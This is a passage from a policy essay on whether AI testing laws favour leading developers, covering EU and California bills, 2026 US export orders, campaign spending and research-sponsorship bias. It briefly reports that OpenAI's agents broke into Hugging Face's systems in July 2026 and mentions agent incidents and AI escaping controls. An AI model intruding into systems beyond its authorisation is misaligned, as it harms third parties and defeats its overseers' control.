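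AI may make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests that some duties should take effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work. The delay would help small companies, but this approach suits paperwork better than laboratory trials, and it would postpone a safety rule until AI had become even more capable.

On current evidence, the three laws do not give the leading firms much protection. The EU's law is the most likely to protect them, because it can impose the full testing duties on a company with little revenue. The risk would grow if legislators brought back compulsory audits without first ensuring there were enough auditors. Legislators could reduce the risk by charging for audits in proportion to revenue, paying public institutes to test small developers' models, and giving companies a year or two to prepare after they cross a threshold. They would still have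 to decide how much testing is enough, and *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) points out that regulators have no established method for judging when a required evaluation is worth the burden.

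## Where investors and their companies stood on AI testing laws

If mandatory tests protect large AI firms, those firms and their shareholders should want them, and smaller rivals should resist. Both groups have had several chances to take a side since 2023, as legislators in Europe, California and Washington considered AI laws. Their positions are imperfect evidence, because a company may back a law it expects to comply with easily, or oppose one over a liability clause that has little to do with testing. A company's lobbying also doesn't show what a shareholder such as Eric Schmidt thinks, since he owns too little of Anthropic to direct it.

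### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly regulated uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on the companies that build general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, late in the negotiations, and proposed that these companies follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties.

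Mistral, then about seven months old, wanted much the same. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules for models. Schmidt had invested in Mistral's first funding round that June.

A small challenger was resisting a rule that would cost it relatively more than its rivals, which fits the entrenchment argument. But OpenAI, then the leading American developer, was not asking for strict rules either. Time had reported in June 2023 that OpenAI lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk.

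In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on testing duties for the largest models. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply, in July 2025. That same month, Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta, a much richer company than Mistral, refused to sign the code, which is hard to explain if large companies saw the Act as protection from competitors.

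The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn helped to found, campaigned to bring general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, although this would also impose duties on Anthropic, in which he had invested. Musk said in November 2023 that he wanted an independent referee to watch the leading AI companies. Schmidt criticised the transparency rules in the Commission's draft in 2021, before Mistral existed, so his shares in Mistral cannot explain that opinion. Mistral's later campaign does not show what he thought of the final text. Reid Hoffman's view of the Act is not established.

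### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was much closer than SB 53 to the kind of law at issue in the entrenchment argument. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them for failing to take reasonable care.

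| Company or investor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements, and welcomed the law once the governor had signed it |
| Google | Opposed it | Belongs to two trade groups that lobbied against it |
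| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Campaigned against it | Warned that it could entrench the biggest companies |
| Musk | Supported it | Not established |

Three of the companies that SB 1047 was supposed to protect from competition opposed it, and Anthropic's support was lukewarm. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. A company trying to burden its rivals with compliance work would be unlikely to ask for weaker enforcement. Legislators accepted many of the requests, and in August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the improved bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain.

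Andreessen Horowitz was the most prominent investor to oppose the bill. It had invested in OpenAI and led a large funding round for Mistral, so like Schmidt it owned stakes in both a leading developer and a challenger. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, also campaigned against the bill. Both presented themselves as defending start-ups and open models, even though the bill applied only to the most expensive models.

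Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered only the largest models, which was meant to spare start-ups, and he rejected it partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

Musk's support for SB 1047 went against his immediate interests, since xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. But he had also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter, as had Tallinn, whose institute supported the bill too. Musk was suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so he might have welcomed rules that slowed the company. These facts don't show where Schmidt or Hoffman stood on either bill.

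Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, dropped the annual audits and mainly required large developers to publish and follow plans that most of them already had. The industry resisted it much less, which suggests that large developers are comfortable with rules that match what they already do. They may value such a law more for making a stricter one seem unnecessary than for its effect on competitors.

In October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who was advising Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Hoffman publicly defended the company, though not a particular law, as one of the industry's "good guys". He was an Anthropic investor by June 2026 and may already have been one when he wrote this.

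### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government showed in June 2026 that control over releases can hurt a leading company. It used an export control, which limits what foreigners may receive. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic had to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

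Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but took both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

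OpenAI was affected while the order was still in force. On 26 June, at the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the government knew who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, which the president's executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out.

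The government's framework covers models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced ones, so it doesn't apply to a start-up with a modest model, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google need the government's goodwill for every major release. The burden therefore falls on the largest developers, whereas the entrenchment argument holds that the fixed cost of compliance hurts small companies most. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Stratfor expected the restrictions to help Chinese developers, who could sell competing models abroad while the American ones were unavailable.

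However, a licensing system can also protect companies that get on well with the government. Adam Conner points out in his Center for American Progress article that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over whether the company was a "supply chain risk", so the June order may reflect hostility as well as concern about the models. Conner adds that the order may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

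Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who may see it. A large developer can ask its contacts in Washington, but a new company may not find out until it is ready to launch.

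The episode also gave companies a reason to want legislation besides shutting out rivals, since a published rule with a right of appeal is easier to plan around than an order that arrives without warning. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban on foreigners chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

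Of the investors who also fund AI safety work, Tallinn expressed the clearest view. He praised the administration's decision to hold back an Anthropic model, although it is unclear whether he meant the June order or a later decision.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to legislators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would have let the evaluators certify themselves. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

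Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order to stop a dangerous model. The judge would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of releasing it. The draft would have overridden California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would also have barred the department from setting safety standards, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

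The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted protection from the government than that it wanted to entrench itself through costly tests, because cheap, self-certified audits would not have burdened a start-up much. Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, links this wish for protection to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. He also thought the draft had good provisions on security and on AI systems that escape their controls. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the clause overriding state laws was not precise enough and would change.

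Six weeks later, Amodei proposed something much stricter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the industry's overall pace. The Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block both training and releases.

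Congress already had competing proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for Transformer, compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. The table adds Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Only through a federal court |
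| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | By blocking dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | By blocking release of models that fall short of government standards |
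| Amodei's plan (November) | Outside auditors and evaluators inside companies | By blocking training or release |

The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would affect competition differently. Under MONITOR, a new developer could have to wait for approval before selling a finished product. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, so a small company would not have to outbid Anthropic for scarce private ones. But the Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and a large company could more easily survive an expensive lawsuit. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

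The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Established companies have probably worked with suitable auditors for years, so a new frontier developer that had to find one in a few weeks would be at a disadvantage.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when their product is a single family of models. He thought the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

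Fixed costs support Sacks's first point, but his second depends on whom the law covers. Amodei describes the plan as legislation for frontier AI, so a bank's customised chatbot would presumably fall outside it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. If legislators extended the law to smaller models, Sacks's criticism would be much stronger.

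Leaders of other AI companies had joined Anthropic in asking for rules. On the day Amodei published the plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for developers to prove their safeguards before going further. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said in an interview that week that there was no way forward without regulation.

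The capture theory predicts this agreement among large companies, but there are other possible explanations. After a summer of incidents with AI agents, politicians were threatening much harsher measures. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested in September that asking for limits might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, were also signalling interest in legislation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

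The companies' sincerity is easier to test through their own conduct. In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Doing this before any law forced its competitors to do the same partly meets Sacks's challenge, although six weeks is a modest delay and Anthropic can end the measures whenever it likes.

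A more basic objection is that the leading company should not write the rules, even with good intentions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition pushes companies to take risks but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A uniform slowdown could keep the companies in their current order. Amodei acknowledges a related problem: his strategy of setting an example for competitors works best if Anthropic leads, but trying to lead also speeds up the whole field.

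Safety groups told Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules (ARI, 2026). The signatories, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and FAR AI, asked for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. FAR AI signed even though it had received a grant from the company-backed AI Safety Fund. However, it tests models, so it could gain work from compulsory audits.

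Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay in September with the words "Dario is right". Berkowitz writes that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 pause letter. A company trailing the leaders, as xAI was, might want a slowdown to gain time to catch up. Tallinn wants to halt training altogether, but Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

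Neither Axios article reports a position from Schmidt or Hoffman. Schmidt opposed the six-month pause in 2023 because he thought it would benefit China. Amodei also worries about China, and would limit any slowdown to the lead American companies hold over Chinese ones. Their shared concern does not show that Schmidt supports the plan.

### Who paid to make the public afraid?

Sacks has also accused safety donors of turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion of spending on AI's existential risks to a small circle of donors. They include Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder later convicted of fraud. Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX all invested in Anthropic, so his accusation partly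 concerns donors who also invested in AI.

Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison does not show that donors caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, replied that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. This suggests that if the donors paid for a propaganda campaign, it did little to spread fear of extinction.

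This accusation is also hard to reconcile with the capture theory. If safety donors made Americans distrust AI, they made it harder for Anthropic to win customers and build data centres. Tallinn and Moskovitz would profit only if the advantage from new rules outweighed the lost business.

### Campaign money on both sides

The largest investor-funded campaign, Leading the Future, has opposed strict AI rules and prefers a single national framework to separate state laws. This network of super PACs (political committees that may raise unlimited sums) started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers are OpenAI president Brockman and investors in OpenAI, including Andreessen Horowitz.

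Public First, a rival network that favours tighter rules, began a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, about one and a half times what Tallinn's fund recommended in its 2025 round. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) went to one New York congressional race, in which Alex Bores, who wrote the original RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher in June. The $21.3 million includes spending by both sides, so it is not the amount the industry spent against Bores.

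Both networks then became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still held $34 million. It had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, which are meant to show voters who is paying.

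*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost in November. Public First, a competitor with an interest in emphasizing the losses, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Brockman's spending is hard to reconcile with the statement he published with Altman. He called for shared limits on superintelligence after funding a network whose best-known target was the legislator who wrote a state testing law. The two are consistent if he wants federal rules and no state ones, but a critic could fairly ask him to fund candidates who would pass the federal rules.

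Among AI developers and their leaders, only Anthropic's campaign spending fits the argument that regulation entrenches market leaders. Anthropic funds campaigns that support regulation, while OpenAI's president and several of its investors have funded campaigns against much of it. If strict rules clearly favored market leaders, these investors would have had reason to support them.

### How one rule affects Schmidt's different holdings

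Many AI rules would help one of Schmidt's holdings and hurt another, since the open-weight developers Mistral and Reflection AI compete with Anthropic.

| Rule | Likely effect on Anthropic | Likely effect on Mistral and Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Testing duties based only on training computation, as in the EU | Small cost | Higher cost relative to revenue, once their models are large enough |
| Duties that depend on revenue, as in SB 53 | Cost now | Exempt from the heaviest duties while they remain small |
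| A government order to withdraw a model | Lost sales | Possibly new customers, especially abroad |
| Approval before each release | Delay, while older models keep earning | Delay, and stricter scrutiny because they cannot recall a downloaded model |

Schmidt's mixed portfolio reduces the conflict of interest less than it might appear, because his Anthropic stake of about $16 billion is probably so much bigger than the others. Suppose his shares in Mistral and Reflection are worth $500 million together, an invented figure. A testing law that cut their value in half but raised Anthropic's by 2% would change his wealth by

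0.02 × $16 billion − 0.5 × $500 million = $320 million − $250 million = $70 million.

Schmidt would gain from a law that badly damaged two of his own companies, but he would lose $570 million if the same law lowered Anthropic's value by 2%. The financial effect of almost any AI law on him therefore depends mainly on what it does to Anthropic, which is hard to predict, as the company's record shows. In 2026 Anthropic lost access to its best models through one kind of government control, drafted a bill to make such control harder, and then asked Congress for more such control.

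## What studies of research sponsorship show

Investors' grants to AI safety are too few and too recent to show whether owning shares affects what a donor funds. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem since the mid-1990s by comparing large numbers of company-funded studies with other studies. No other field has measured the effects of a funder's financial interest so thoroughly, although a drug company is in a different position from a donor who owns 1% of Anthropic.

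### Drug and device trials

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method for studying the effects of sponsorship. Researchers choose a type of treatment, sort the published trials by who paid for them, and compare the outcomes. This works well in medicine because most trial reports list their funding sources, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to combine.

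Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 such papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. It reports each difference as a risk ratio, which is the rate of an outcome among industry-sponsored studies divided by the rate among the others. The last column of the table applies that ratio to a hypothetical group in which 50 of every 100 independent studies had the outcome.

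| Outcome | Papers combined | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Industry-sponsored studies per 100, if the independent figure is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 64 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 42 |
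| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Too uncertain to say |

Cochrane rates the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The third row suggests that some of the slant arises when authors interpret their data, since they can draw a favorable conclusion from a disappointing result.

Sloppy methods do not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored trials were about as good as other trials at assigning patients fairly and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets the treatment. A reviewer using a standard checklist would therefore have missed the bias.

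Part of the gap could arise without bias, because companies probably prefer to test drugs that already look promising. But they also choose what to test them against. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind doesn't show whether a competitor's drug works better.

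The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials funded by industry and others (80%). Both groups had industry funding, so these figures don't compare industry-funded research with independent research. The difference may mean that co-funders restrain companies, or that companies seek partners for trials that are more likely to fail.

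### Steering the questions

A sponsor can also influence research before anyone collects data, by deciding which questions to pay for. By September 2017, at least 36 studies had looked at this in various fields. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to favour work on things it can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents and found strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten examined researchers' experiences and found that most researchers knew sponsors could influence their priorities.

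For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises work by Fabbri and colleagues on projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10% concerned highly processed food.

Suppose a company funds 100 projects in those proportions, and half the projects on each subject find a link with obesity. That would produce 20 papers linking obesity to lack of exercise and five linking it to processed food. All 25 could be honest and correct, but someone who counted them would think the case against inactivity was four times as strong as the case against processed food.

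Steering research toward certain topics is much harder to detect than slanting its results. A researcher can find a slant by comparing company-funded and independent studies of the same drug, but to find steering they would have to compare the existing studies with ones that nobody carried out. There is also no agreement on how many obesity studies should be about food, so a company can always say that it funds exercise research because exercise matters.

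The evidence on whether sponsors steer research agendas is less settled. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found that ties with industry skew academic agendas, while others found no significant effect. It adds that surveys and interviews can miss this effect, because researchers may not notice what has influenced their choice of subject. Holly Elmore suspects that the people who allocate Jaan Tallinn's grants may also not notice what influences their choices.

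### Measurements of industry money in AI

In 2021 Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) report in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. This figure shows how common such ties were but does not measure what the papers concluded.

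*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reported that five of the 17 researchers who wrote an article advising governments on AI policy had undisclosed affiliations with companies. One of the five had co-founded World Labs, in which Eric Schmidt has invested.

Gnewuch and colleagues examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. They identified funders from the acknowledgements, which is more precise than inferring them from authors' employers but misses funding that authors forgot to mention. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

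Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for those with no declared funding. The difference is large, but companies may simply have better data, more computing power and well-known researchers. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that company-funded research is insular. Company-funded papers cited one another two percentage points more than average, but this bias towards their own group was even larger among publicly funded and unfunded papers.

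In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading developers and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies' research concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

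Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with particular risks. They divided each paper's count among its authors' institutions, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Subject | Share of companies' papers | Share of universities' papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medical settings | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
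| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, but the share of their papers on accuracy, which customers care about a great deal, was twice that of universities. This resembles the medical finding that industry favours research with a commercial use. Universities did no better than companies on persuasion and addiction, so a shortage of research on a subject is not necessarily caused by financial interest. The counts are also small, with only eight company papers on misinformation.

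Strauss and colleagues compare authors by where they work, not by who funds them, so a professor with a grant from OpenAI would count as a university author. The Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder, helped fund the study, which criticises Anthropic among others.

Social media research offers a more detailed comparison and involves some of the same companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in prominent journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

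The ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains why a company might like that pattern. If users spread false stories because they are careless, the remedy is to educate users or have them label posts, and the company can leave its algorithm alone. A company can encourage this view by funding sincere researchers who already hold it, without corrupting anyone. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot show that money caused the pattern. Misinformation researchers may have more ties because they need more help from companies, for instance to run experiments.

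Several AI safety and ethics experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about similar pressures and questioned the rigour and neutrality of research by companies. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, funds student fellowships at universities partly for this reason. One interviewee also said that AI safety researchers can be prejudiced against traditional academic work.

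None of these studies separates gifts by individual investors from other money, and such a study may not exist. Gnewuch and colleagues count a funder as industry only if it is neither public nor nonprofit. A grant from a Schmidt or Omidyar foundation would therefore fall into the same group as one from the German government. If investors' gifts affect research, this method would hide the effect and make company money look less distinctive than it is. None of the studies compares AI safety findings on the same question by who paid for the research, as Cochrane did for drugs.

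### How far the medical evidence carries over

Slanted findings are probably less common when a foundation only provides the money for a study than when a drug company sponsors a trial. If a trial persuades doctors to prescribe a drug, its maker receives the profit. A foundation does not sell the model that its grantee tests, and Schmidt would gain only about 1% of whatever a reassuring study added to Anthropic's value. Drug companies also have more ways to affect the result, because they often design the trials, analyse the data and employ some of the authors. In the highly cited trials of 2019 to 2022, results favoured the sponsor 91% of the time when an author worked for industry and 79% of the time otherwise.

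A drug company wants studies to show that its drug works, but it is harder to say which findings an AI investor would want. A finding that Claude can help with dangerous virology might hurt Anthropic's sales, or it might persuade other investors that the company is ahead. Researchers need to agree on which results count as favourable before they can calculate a risk ratio for them.

The evidence on how sponsors steer research is easier to apply. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* notes that sponsorship can affect research through how the question is framed, even when the methods are sound. A foundation frames questions whenever it writes a call for proposals, and it can leave out a whole subject, as Schmidt Sciences has done with policy. Programmes that AI companies help fund and run, such as the AI Safety Fund, are closer to the medical case in both respects.

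### Grant budgets and AI share prices

A safety researcher can depend on AI companies' success even if every donor is indifferent to the findings, because much of the money for future grants consists of AI shares. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that three sources held about $370 billion for charity:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, then valued at $850 billion, was worth about $220 billion.
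- Anthropic's founders owned about 13% of a company valued at $900 billion and had pledged 80% of their wealth, which comes to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees had set aside perhaps $60 billion through a programme in which the company matches their gifts.

Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% a year:

370 × 0.10 = $37 billion.

If the shares lost half their value and donors kept to the same percentage, the yearly sum would be

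370 × 0.5 × 0.10 = $18.5 billion.

The May valuations are out of date. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, and *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives OpenAI's latest target as $1.25 trillion. With Ransohoff's percentages, and the employees' share scaled up in proportion, the total rises to about $580 billion. The figure is rough because OpenAI has not yet reached its target and selling new shares dilutes existing holders.

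| Valuations | Assets | Yearly giving at 10% | Yearly giving at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $370 billion | $37 billion | $5.6 billion |
| May 2026, halved | $185 billion | $18.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Late 2026 | $580 billion | $58 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Late 2026, halved | $290 billion | $29 billion | $4.4 billion |

The last column reflects an objection from a participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, who points out that the rich gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier periods of great new wealth. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 0.5% of Ransohoff's figure for its assets. The donors' generosity may therefore matter more than a crash. Most of the money will also go to causes other than AI safety, such as health. But the estimate excludes outside investors such as Tallinn and Schmidt.

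TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook shares, but TNW expects AI shares to supply much of the next wave of funding. A crash in those shares could then shrink the budgets of outside investigators just when people most needed their work.

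How badly a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt safety research depends partly on its cause. Researchers would have less to test if models had stopped improving, but more if a model had caused a disaster. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a grant-maker asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10%.

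### What happened when a donor's shares fell

Open Philanthropy went through a smaller version of this in 2022, when the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, collapsed. Berger and Favaloro (2022) said in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about 40% in half a year. It had planned to give $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates health and poverty programmes, but gave $350 million, which was still more than the year before.

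Berger and Favaloro expected research grants to be cut less than grants for things like mosquito nets. Mosquito-net charities can spend almost any sum about equally well, so many of their grants are just above the funder's minimum standard, and a small rise in that standard rules them out. Research projects vary more, and the best ones stay well above that standard. However, Berger (2024) reports in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the funder paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause only in early 2023.

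A chart in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* shows little correlation between Moskovitz's wealth and the organisation's spending up to 2022. A donor who gives away a small part of a fortune each year can keep budgets steady when markets fall. The table above halves grants when prices halve, so it probably overstates the fall in grants in the first year or two after a crash.

FTX's charitable fund disappeared when the exchange went bankrupt in late 2022. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others had to return what they had received. Berger wrote that the collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half.

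All of this can happen without a donor interfering. A researcher whose next grant depends on Anthropic's share price has a reason to hope the company does well, and may find it a little harder to recommend that governments halt its work. A single study will hardly ever move the price, so this incentive is more likely to affect the outlook of a whole field than a particular finding. Funders could reduce the problem by selling some of their AI shares early and paying multi-year grants up front.

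### A study that could settle the question

The most direct way to test whether a stake in a company affects a donor's grants is to compare the grants made before and after the donor buys or sells the stake. Reviewers would read each proposal without knowing its date or funder and judge whether the work could hurt the company, for example by investigating its broken promises or supporting a ban on its product. They would do the same for funders whose holdings had not changed, to account for shifts in the whole field's priorities over time.

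Suppose such unwelcome projects made up 12% of a donor's awards before the purchase and 6% afterwards, while at the other funders they went from 12% to 10%. The estimated effect of the stake would be

(6 − 12) − (10 − 12) = −4 percentage points.

Researchers would need about 700 awards in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a rate of 6% compared with 10%, by the usual statistical standard. Schmidt Sciences had listed 47 safety awards by September 2026. With around 60 awards in each group, a study could detect only a much larger effect, such as a fall from 30% to 10%. Researchers would therefore have to combine awards from many donors or analyse all the applications, which far outnumber awards.

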